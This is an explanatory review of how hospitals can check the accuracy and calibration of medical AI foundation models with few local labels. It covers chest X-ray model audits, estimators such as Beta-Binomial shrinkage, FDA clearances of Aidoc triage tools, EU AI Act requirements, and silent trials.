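If the true rate is 90%, the standard error of the observed rate is 2.1 percentage points with 200 labels, so the observed rate will usually lie between 86% and 94%. With 25 labels, the standard error is 6 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

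One overall rate can hide large differences, though. A model may be reliable when it reports no collapsed lung but not when it reports one. With six findings and two possible answers for each, there are 12 rates to estimate. Even if 200 labels were divided evenly among them, each rate would get about 17, and the standard error at 90% agreement would be 7 percentage points. But most findings are absent from most X-rays, so some rates would be estimated from only a few labels.

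### An audit of three chest X-ray models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, studied this problem with models that take an image and a written question and reply in text. The general medical models were MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Med 7B, and CheXagent 8B specialises in chest X-rays. Such models commonly answer "present" or "absent" without giving a probability that temperature scaling could adjust.

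The X-rays came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR (intensive-care patients at an American academic hospital), OpenI (mostly routine American outpatients) and PadChest (a Spanish regional hospital). The six findings were atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), oedema, fluid around the lungs, and pneumothorax.

The audit estimates "reference agreement", or how often a model's answer matches the label in the hospital's collection. This can differ from clinical correctness because software extracted the labels from radiology reports. A member of the research team who read 150 of the studies without seeing the models' answers agreed only moderately with the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

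High agreement with the labels can also be clinically worthless. On PadChest, MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 answers. Because no finding had a prevalence above 9.3%, MedGemma agreed with the labels at least about 90% of the time on every finding, yet it missed every patient who had one. LLaVA-Med answered "absent" all 60,070 times when asked for a statement on each finding, and "yes" every time when asked yes-or-no questions. Yu and colleagues left LLaVA-Med out of the main comparison.

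Agreement elsewhere was a poor guide to agreement at a new hospital. Based on the other two collections, MedGemma's predicted agreement on MIMIC-CXR was 97.0%, but its actual agreement was 60.2%. Some of this gap may come from the labels. The MIMIC-CXR software often recorded a finding as uncertain or unmentioned, and the audit scored only the 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 answers that had definite labels.

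### Estimating agreement from a few labels

Yu and colleagues compared ten estimators of the agreement rate in each cell, their term for a combination of hospital, finding and answer. The simplest estimator, a constant, gives every answer the same rate, calculated from the two other hospitals' data and the local labels together. The other hospitals' data far outnumber even 200 local labels, so the constant barely reflects the new hospital.

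Another approach is to rely on local counts alone. If the model was right in three out of three cases, the raw rate is 100%, but three cases are too few to trust that figure. The audit uses a logistic regression fitted only to local labels, with a penalty that makes extreme estimates more moderate.

Beta-Binomial shrinkage combines the local counts in a cell with a prior, a starting estimate that counts as a certain number of imaginary cases. With $y$ agreements in $n$ local cases and a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior, the estimate is

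$$\hat{p} = \frac{y + \alpha}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

A Beta(18, 2) prior is equivalent to 20 earlier cases with 18 agreements, a rate of 0.90. If the model then agrees with 6 of 10 local labels, the estimated agreement rate is 24/30, or 0.80, between the prior's 0.90 and the local 0.60. With 60 agreements in 100 local labels, the estimate would be 78/120, or 0.65, because the prior matters less as labels accumulate.

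The weight of the prior depends on how much agreement varies between cells. If the cells have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, then

$$\alpha + \beta = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1$$

with a minimum of 1. A prior worth 20 cases at 90% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between cells. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the prior would be worth only 1.25 cases, and 6 agreements in 10 would give an estimate of 0.63. In the audit, most of the cells that set the prior came from the other two hospitals.

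The structured model, HD-Cal, is a logistic regression on all three hospitals' data. For answer $r$ ("present" or "absent"), finding $k$ and hospital $d$, the probability of agreement is

$$P(\text{agreement}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_r + \beta_k + \beta_d + \beta_{d,k})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The interaction $\beta_{d,k}$ allows a finding to be unusually hard at one hospital. For example, the model may do badly on oedema in MIMIC-CXR even after allowing for its general difficulty with oedema and with that hospital. But $\beta_r$ is shared, so HD-Cal assumes that switching from "absent" to "present" changes the log-odds of agreement equally at every hospital.

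### What 25 to 200 labels achieved

Yu and colleagues treated each of three hospitals in turn as the new one, with 25, 50, 100 or 200 local labels. Each label gives the correct answer for one finding on an X-ray. They tested two models at each hospital, which makes six deployments, or 24 settings across the four label counts. They repeated each setting ten times with different randomly chosen labels.

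In three of the six deployments (MedGemma on OpenI and PadChest, and CheXagent on PadChest), every estimator except the constant had an ECE below 0.03 by 200 labels, and their ECEs differed by less than 0.014. Positive labels are rare in both collections, so an answer of "absent" nearly always matches the label and there is little variation to estimate.

The choice of estimator mattered more in the other three deployments. The table gives averages over all 24 settings.

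| Estimator | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| HD-Cal | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| HD-Cal with more weight on local labels | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Local labels only (logistic regression) | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| Beta-Binomial shrinkage | 0.054 | 0.085 |

Beta-Binomial shrinkage had a lower ECE than HD-Cal in 23 of the 24 settings. Its ECE averaged 0.054 over all four label budgets, compared with 0.114 for HD-Cal. These figures measure how well each estimator predicted agreement, not how often MedGemma or CheXagent was wrong.

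Most of Beta-Binomial's advantage over HD-Cal came from one hospital's dataset, MIMIC-CXR. For MedGemma on that dataset with 200 labels, ECE was 0.366 for the constant, 0.209 for HD-Cal and 0.078 for Beta-Binomial. The average difference in Brier score between HD-Cal and Beta-Binomial was 0.084 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.008 on OpenI and practically zero on PadChest. With only three hospitals, the confidence interval for the overall difference just includes zero.

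Giving the local labels the same total weight as the other hospitals' data roughly halved HD-Cal's ECE without changing its structure, so its interaction terms do not seem to be the problem. Without this reweighting, 200 local labels have too little influence to overcome what the model learned from the other hospitals.

ECE alone would be a bad way to choose between these estimators. A constant estimate based only on the new hospital's labels was not among the ten, but at 60% agreement and with 200 labels, its expected ECE would be about 0.03, better than Beta-Binomial's 0.078. Yet it would give every answer the same estimate of about 60%, so a doctor could not tell which findings to trust. The Brier score penalises that lack of information.

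Yu and colleagues also tried choosing an estimator for each deployment by testing the candidates on the other two hospitals. This gave an average Brier score of 0.108, worse than always using Beta-Binomial (0.085) or always using the local logistic regression (0.085 to 0.086). The two fixed choices were too close to rank. Switching only the version of the software library shifted the ECE of some logistic models by up to 0.23, with the largest shifts on MIMIC-CXR when there were few local labels.

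For individual cells, the Beta-Binomial method's 95% intervals for agreement on the remaining cases were 30 percentage points wide on average, yet they contained the true figure only 87% of the time, and 78% on MIMIC-CXR. A few hundred labels can therefore be used to estimate a model's overall agreement at a hospital quite precisely, but not its agreement on each finding.

A check against local labels also holds only for the prompt that was tested. When Yu and colleagues asked separate yes-or-no questions instead of requesting a statement on each finding, MedGemma gave the same answer 90% of the time and CheXagent 85%. Accuracy fell by 3 points for MedGemma and 11 for CheXagent. A hospital that changes the prompt needs to compare the new answers with the labels again.

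### Fewer labels when the model gives probabilities

All these estimators give the same rate to every case in a cell. For the yes-or-no questions, confidence calculated from the logits of the two answers could separate right answers from wrong ones within a cell. It predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.80 for MedGemma and 0.74 for CheXagent. A hospital with access to the logits would have information about individual patients that counts of past agreements cannot provide.

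Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained linear probes on 15 frozen encoders to recognise five types of white blood cell. Expected calibration error was 0.004 on held-out images from the original collection, but averaged 0.35 on three other collections with different microscopes or scanners. Fitting a temperature on the original images hardly helped, because the probes were already well calibrated there.

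Fitting the temperature on new images worked much better. Four labels reduced average ECE from 0.351 to 0.165, 16 labels to 0.100 and 32 labels to 0.088. Using every label in the new collection reduced it to 0.074, so most of the possible improvement came from the first 16. Temperature scaling needed far fewer labels than the audit because it estimates one number per model and scanner, not a separate rate for every finding and answer.

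Recalibration made the probes less overconfident, but their answers were still often wrong. The best temperature improved the average Brier score from 0.78 to 0.60. Giving each cell type a probability of 20%, without looking at the image, would score 0.80. The collections lack consistent patient identifiers, so the labelled and test images may include cells from the same patients.

### Health-record models at other hospitals

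In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) had already studied how few labels a transferred model needs on health records. The model had learned from the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients by predicting the next code for a diagnosis, test, drug or procedure. They applied it to patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to adults in Boston's MIMIC-IV collection.

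Guo, Fries and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and used local labels to train a linear head for each of eight tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, a long stay or severe anaemia. For comparison, they trained gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, on counts of the codes in each patient's record. With all available training labels, the foundation model's average ECE was 0.005 at SickKids and 0.007 on MIMIC, compared with 0.015 and 0.016 for gradient boosting.

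They then reduced the number of training labels:

| Training labels per task | SickKids: boosting | SickKids: foundation model | MIMIC: boosting | MIMIC: foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.014 | 0.188 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

The foundation model's advantage was large with up to eight labels and small with more. With 32 labels on MIMIC, gradient boosting was significantly better calibrated, but its AUC was only 0.57, so it barely distinguished patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

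These label counts also understate the work involved. Guo, Fries and colleagues chose training samples in which, where possible, half the patients had the outcome. They then converted the predictions back to realistic risks using each hospital's true outcome rate, which a hospital would have to know. They also kept the full validation set for tuning. At SickKids, 0.6% of patients died in hospital, so finding 16 deaths for a balanced sample of 32 would mean going through about 2,800 admissions. This is easy for deaths because hospitals already record them, but expensive for a diagnosis that an expert must confirm.

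A hospital can also continue pretraining the model on its own unlabelled records. This raised the average AUC from 0.880 to 0.901 at SickKids and from 0.828 to 0.848 on MIMIC. Calibration barely changed, with ECE going from 0.005 to 0.006 at SickKids and from 0.007 to 0.005 on MIMIC.

Later work is less favourable to foundation models. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with conventional methods on 14 tasks at Columbia University's medical centre. When training labels were plentiful, average ECE was 0.01 to 0.02 for every method. With few labels, it was 0.07 to 0.08 for the foundation models and 0.04 for the best conventional method, even though the best foundation model ranked patients better.

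This seems to contradict the 2023 study, possibly because the methods differ. Guo, Fries and colleagues corrected the predictions using the known outcome rate, which removes a large source of error when labels are few. Jeanselme and colleagues also took the best of four conventional methods, including logistic regression, for each task. They pretrained these six models on Columbia's own records, so the models' weak calibration with few labels did not come from a change of hospital.

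To test such a change, they took another model pretrained at Stanford and trained its heads on Columbia labels. This model consistently did worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and worse than the conventional methods. Guo, Fries and colleagues had found a Stanford model competitive in Toronto and Boston, so success at two hospitals does not guarantee success at a third.

More local training does not always improve calibration. *ICare-DT* (2026) reports how earlier versions of its intensive-care forecasting model transferred from the eICU collection to MIMIC-III. As the models were fine-tuned on growing shares of MIMIC-III, their AUC rose steadily, meaning they ranked patients by risk of death more accurately. But their calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.059 to 0.078. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed this decline in calibration.

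Some newer models make predictions without training on local labels. *MedJev* (2026) describes a language model that gives probabilities for medical decisions in a single pass. Supervised models generally needed more labelled examples to rank patients as well, but the language model overestimated the risk of death in hospital and needed local recalibration. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues (2026) present a model from the health-record company Epic that simulates possible futures for a patient. They list local calibration and performance in new settings among what still needs checking.

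### Representations that carry their own uncertainty

A standard encoder gives a patient with one blood test the same kind of representation as a patient with years of records. Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data*, propose replacing the single vector with a probability distribution over vectors. For a record $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(x)$, which describe a Gaussian distribution over the patient's possible underlying states. The head makes a prediction for each of $K$ random draws $z_k$ from that distribution and averages them:

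$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid z_k)$$

If half the plausible states imply a 90% risk and the other half 30%, the prediction is 60%. More complete records should narrow the distribution and so make the prediction more certain.

During pretraining, the model fills in hidden parts of a record. Zhou and colleagues also create two partial versions of the same record by hiding different parts, and penalise the model if the two versions' distributions differ. This should encourage the model to keep what is true of the patient and ignore which tests a doctor happened to order.

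The penalty partly conflicts with the method's purpose, because a sparse version of a record should have a wider distribution than a nearly complete one. For example, two one-dimensional distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2 receive a penalty of 1.125 under the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the proposed measures. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward equal uncertainty about both versions, and other parts of the training have to counteract it.

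The method nevertheless did better in the experiments. Its ECE was 0.041, compared with 0.068 for a version of the same model with single vectors and 0.067 without the consistency penalty. AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.861 with complete data, and from 0.743 to 0.772 when the researchers hid 75% of the data types. They say the width of the distribution correlates with how hard a case is to predict, but give no figure.

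All the data came from MIMIC, and the results are averages over three training runs. Zhou and colleagues removed data artificially, but in practice data are missing because doctors decide which tests to order, and those decisions differ between hospitals. Zhou and colleagues also mention using calibration losses or temperature scaling but don't say whether they did the same for the comparison models, so the distributions may not explain all of the improvement in ECE.

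They did not test the method at a second hospital. The width of the distribution is meant to reflect what is missing from a patient's record, but a new hospital may have complete records and still use codes differently or have a lower death rate. The distribution could then be narrow even though the predicted risk is wrong. The hospital would still need local labels to check the predictions.

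## What medical device review asks for before deployment

A regulator has usually reviewed a commercial diagnostic tool before a hospital can test it on its own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for many of the devices it clears. Two of these summaries cover tools that the company Aidoc built on a foundation model. Both give accuracy figures but no information on calibration or the uncertainty of individual results.

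### A rib-fracture tool and its successor

BriefCase-Triage examines CT scans of adults and flags those that appear to show three or more acute rib fractures. The radiologist gets a notification with a low-quality preview and can read that scan ahead of the others. A radiologist still reads every scan in full, so if the tool misses a fracture, this should delay the diagnosis but not prevent it.

The FDA cleared this version in December 2024, 26 days after receiving the application. Aidoc used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, here the previous version of the same tool. Aidoc says the new version is built on its CARE1 foundation model. The FDA summary refers only to changes in how Aidoc trained the algorithm and does not mention a foundation model.

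A second clearance, from March 2026, covers four other CT findings: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. This time the FDA summary describes an algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model.

| | Rib fractures (2024) | Four findings (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 308 | 280 per finding |
| Clinical sites | 5, all in the US | 6, all in the US |
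| Share with the finding | 34% | 48–49% |
| AUC | 0.972 | 0.989–0.999 |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 94.8–97.8% |
| Specificity | 95.1% | 95.9–99.3% |
| Calibration | None reported | None reported |

Sensitivity is how often the tool flags a scan that has the finding, and specificity is how often it does not flag a scan that lacks the finding. In both studies, three senior radiologists determined the correct answers.

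The figures are high, but it isn't clear that the foundation model improved them. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA documents, lists an AUC of 0.976 for a 2021 version of the rib tool, with slightly higher sensitivity (96.7%) and lower specificity (90.4%). Aidoc tested the two versions on different scans, so the comparison is rough.

The test scans were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans, so the same hospital could have supplied training scans one year and test scans the next. A model that relied on features specific to that hospital's scans could still have passed. For the rib study, Aidoc also excluded scans with motion or severe metal artefacts.

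Both summaries list how many scans came from each scanner manufacturer, but they don't break down accuracy by manufacturer or by hospital. The rib study had about 21 positive scans per site, too few to measure sensitivity at each one. It would also help to know how many of the 134 patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, because some X-ray classifiers have relied on the tube to detect the condition.

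### What a flag is worth at another hospital

A doctor who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This likelihood is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the finding is. For a tool that only flags scans, it is the closest equivalent to a stated probability.

In the rib study, the tool flagged 99 of the 104 scans with fractures and 10 of the 204 without, so 91% of its flags were right (its positive predictive value). But a third of the study's scans showed fractures, far more than most hospitals would see. The summary also gives an unlabeled figure of 68.3%, evidently another positive predictive value. This matches a fracture rate of 10%, which the summary doesn't state. If 2% of a hospital's scans show fractures, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 28%. The old version covered only chest CT, while the new one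 covers any CT that includes the ribs, which probably lowers the fracture rate.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. The tool flags a scan when its score passes a fixed threshold. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but the tool would flag more healthy patients. Aidoc's main performance goal was an AUC above 0.95, with minimums of 80% for sensitivity and specificity. None of these metrics shows whether a score means the same thing at two hospitals.

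Leaving out calibration is defensible for a triage tool, because the tool only has to rank scans. Evidence without calibration would be inadequate for a tool that reports a patient's risk of cancer.

### What the FDA's guidance adds

The FDA's general recommendations for such devices aren't yet in force, and they will be non-binding even when final. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), released in January 2025 as a draft marked "not for implementation", covers what manufacturers should include in an application and how they should manage risk over a device's whole life. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, it moved to the top-priority list in October 2026, along with a planned draft on generative AI.

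The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. The National Law Review dates the first version to December 2024 and the current one to August 2025. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

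A plan for the rib tool might let Aidoc retrain the algorithm on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity and specificity on a reserved test set stayed above 90%. A plan for a tool that reports probabilities could similarly require calibration error to stay below a limit. Such a plan works only for changes the manufacturer can foresee, which is a problem if another company controls the encoder.

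### Europe's accuracy requirement, from August 2028

Under the EU's AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess that device. Article 15 of the Act sets a binding requirement that high-risk systems achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state the systems' level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, including those that arise in their surroundings.

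The article doesn't prescribe a metric. A manufacturer could presumably declare an AUC, a sensitivity and a specificity, as Aidoc did in the United States, and leave out calibration. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The rules will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that legislators considered removing medical devices from the directly applicable part of the Act but decided against it. The Commission can still limit individual requirements where device law already gives equal protection, so Article 15 may not fully apply to these devices.

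### The guideline that does mention calibration

Scientific journals are more explicit than regulators. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Authors should specify how they evaluated performance, and the checklist names calibration, discrimination (how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome) and clinical utility. They should give results with confidence intervals, including for important patient subgroups, and describe any recalibration. If they examined differences between hospitals, they should report those too.

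TRIPOD+AI covers what authors should report but sets no minimum standard for the model's performance. A paper on a badly calibrated model can comply fully by reporting the poor calibration. The checklist also does not legally bind manufacturers. But a summary that followed it would have to state the fracture rate behind the 68.3%, and readers could then work out the figure for their own hospital.

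### Running a model without showing anyone the result

A silent trial tests a model on live patients as they arrive, without showing its output to the staff treating them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what the patients turned out to have. The predictions don't influence care, so they can't change which patients get further tests. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists silent trials, under the name "shadow deployment", among the pre-release checks the FDA is considering for generative AI. The EU amendment extends the rules on real-world testing to AI in medical devices.

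In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. It had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two silent-trial datasets. A change in image format is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but a test on stored images from the original collection would not have revealed it.

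*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella et al., 2025) reports a silent trial of a model with a pretrained encoder. The model is an open pathology model fine-tuned to predict from ordinary stained slides whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Its AUC was 0.847 on internal test slides, 0.870 on slides from other centres and 0.890 in the silent trial. The silent trial included only primary tumours, while the earlier figures also covered metastases, so the model may not have done better on live patients than on comparable stored slides. Its performance clearly didn't drop sharply, however. Campanella and colleagues estimate that the model could reduce rapid genetic tests by up to 43% without lowering the current standard of performance.

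These headline results are AUCs, so they don't show whether the predicted probabilities were right. A silent trial could easily measure that too, especially for a triage tool, because radiologists already read every scan and their reports supply the labels. If 2% of a hospital's scans show several rib fractures, a silent run of 1,000 scans would produce about 67 flags. The standard error of the positive predictive value would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 28% from 68%.

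### Whether one intended use is enough

Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) argue in *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* that foundation models violate several basic principles of the standard approach to assessing reliability in machine learning. They conclude that trusting these models requires rethinking what guarantees to ask for.

The standard approach is to fix a task, sample cases from the population where the model will be used, and hold some back to estimate the error rate. An encoder has no fixed task, so it has no error rate to estimate. Its pretraining data may also be so large or so poorly documented that a later user can't tell whether it included the test images. For a chatbot that answers any medical question, it isn't clear what population of questions to sample from.

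Hospitals use devices with a stated purpose, such as flagging three or more rib fractures on adult CT scans, rather than an encoder alone. A regulator can test such a device without knowing where its features came from, and the FDA cleared the rib fracture tool on this basis. The same principle applies to a device with several purposes. Aidoc, for example, tested each of its device's four findings separately.

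I find no flaw in this reply, but it covers only the average performance of one version of one device on the kinds of patients in its test.

Testing each device's accuracy separately doesn't reveal which failures several devices share. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* describes a product, cleared in January 2026, that uses the CARE model to bring 14 findings into one workflow. If new scanner software changed the model's representations, all 14 could become less accurate at once. Fourteen unrelated tools would be less likely to fail together, but 14 separate accuracy studies would look the same in both cases.

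The reply is also weaker for generative devices, which may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for monitoring afterwards. Monitoring accuracy requires correct answers from each hospital to compare with the device's outputs, so hospitals would take on part of the labelling work from the manufacturer's study.

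In MedTech Dive, a trade news site, a researcher named Paschali advises testing foundation models on every claimed task across patient subgroups and scanner types, and adding rare diseases as a stress test. The site also reports that some researchers hope these models will need less local testing, because their training data come from more regions, hospitals and machines. Paschali's advice is better supported, because pathology encoders with very broad pretraining still encode which hospital an image came from. A benchmark such as PathoROB can measure this effect before anyone builds a device on these encoders.

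### Who answers for an updated encoder

In the United States, the company that markets the device is responsible for it. In its letter for the March 2026 clearance, the FDA reminds Aidoc that manufacturers must review and approve every change to a device's design, even if the change doesn't require a new application. Aidoc developed the CARE model itself and fine-tuned its devices from a locked version, so the encoder shouldn't change without Aidoc's knowledge.

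Device review is harder for a manufacturer that builds on another company's model. According to MedTech Dive, neither the manufacturer nor the FDA may know how such a model works. If the supplier retrains the encoder from scratch, the existing heads fail obviously because the coordinates no longer mean what they did. A lighter update is more dangerous because the heads may keep working but output slightly wrong probabilities. For example, fine-tuning with SPECTRA worsened calibration for some pathology encoders.

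Each device therefore needs retesting after an update. At 280 cases per finding, 14 findings would require 3,920 labelled results, although one scan can provide results for several findings. A manufacturer that has the encoder's weights can keep using the old copy until it finishes these tests, but one that relies on an online service needs the supplier to keep the old version running.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's foundation model, and raises change control plans as one possible route, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another proposal is a master file, in which the model's developer gives the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers can refer to in their applications.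 Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing views.

The AI Act places the main responsibility on the company that markets the high-risk system. It requires that company and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An encoder that only processes chest X-rays may not qualify as one, so a manufacturer that downloads a free, open-source version might have no right to be told about its known faults.

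According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the EU market before the Act's rules for them apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the encoder could well count as such a change, so after August 2028 a manufacturer might keep an old encoder to avoid the requirements, even if a newer one would give better-calibrated results.
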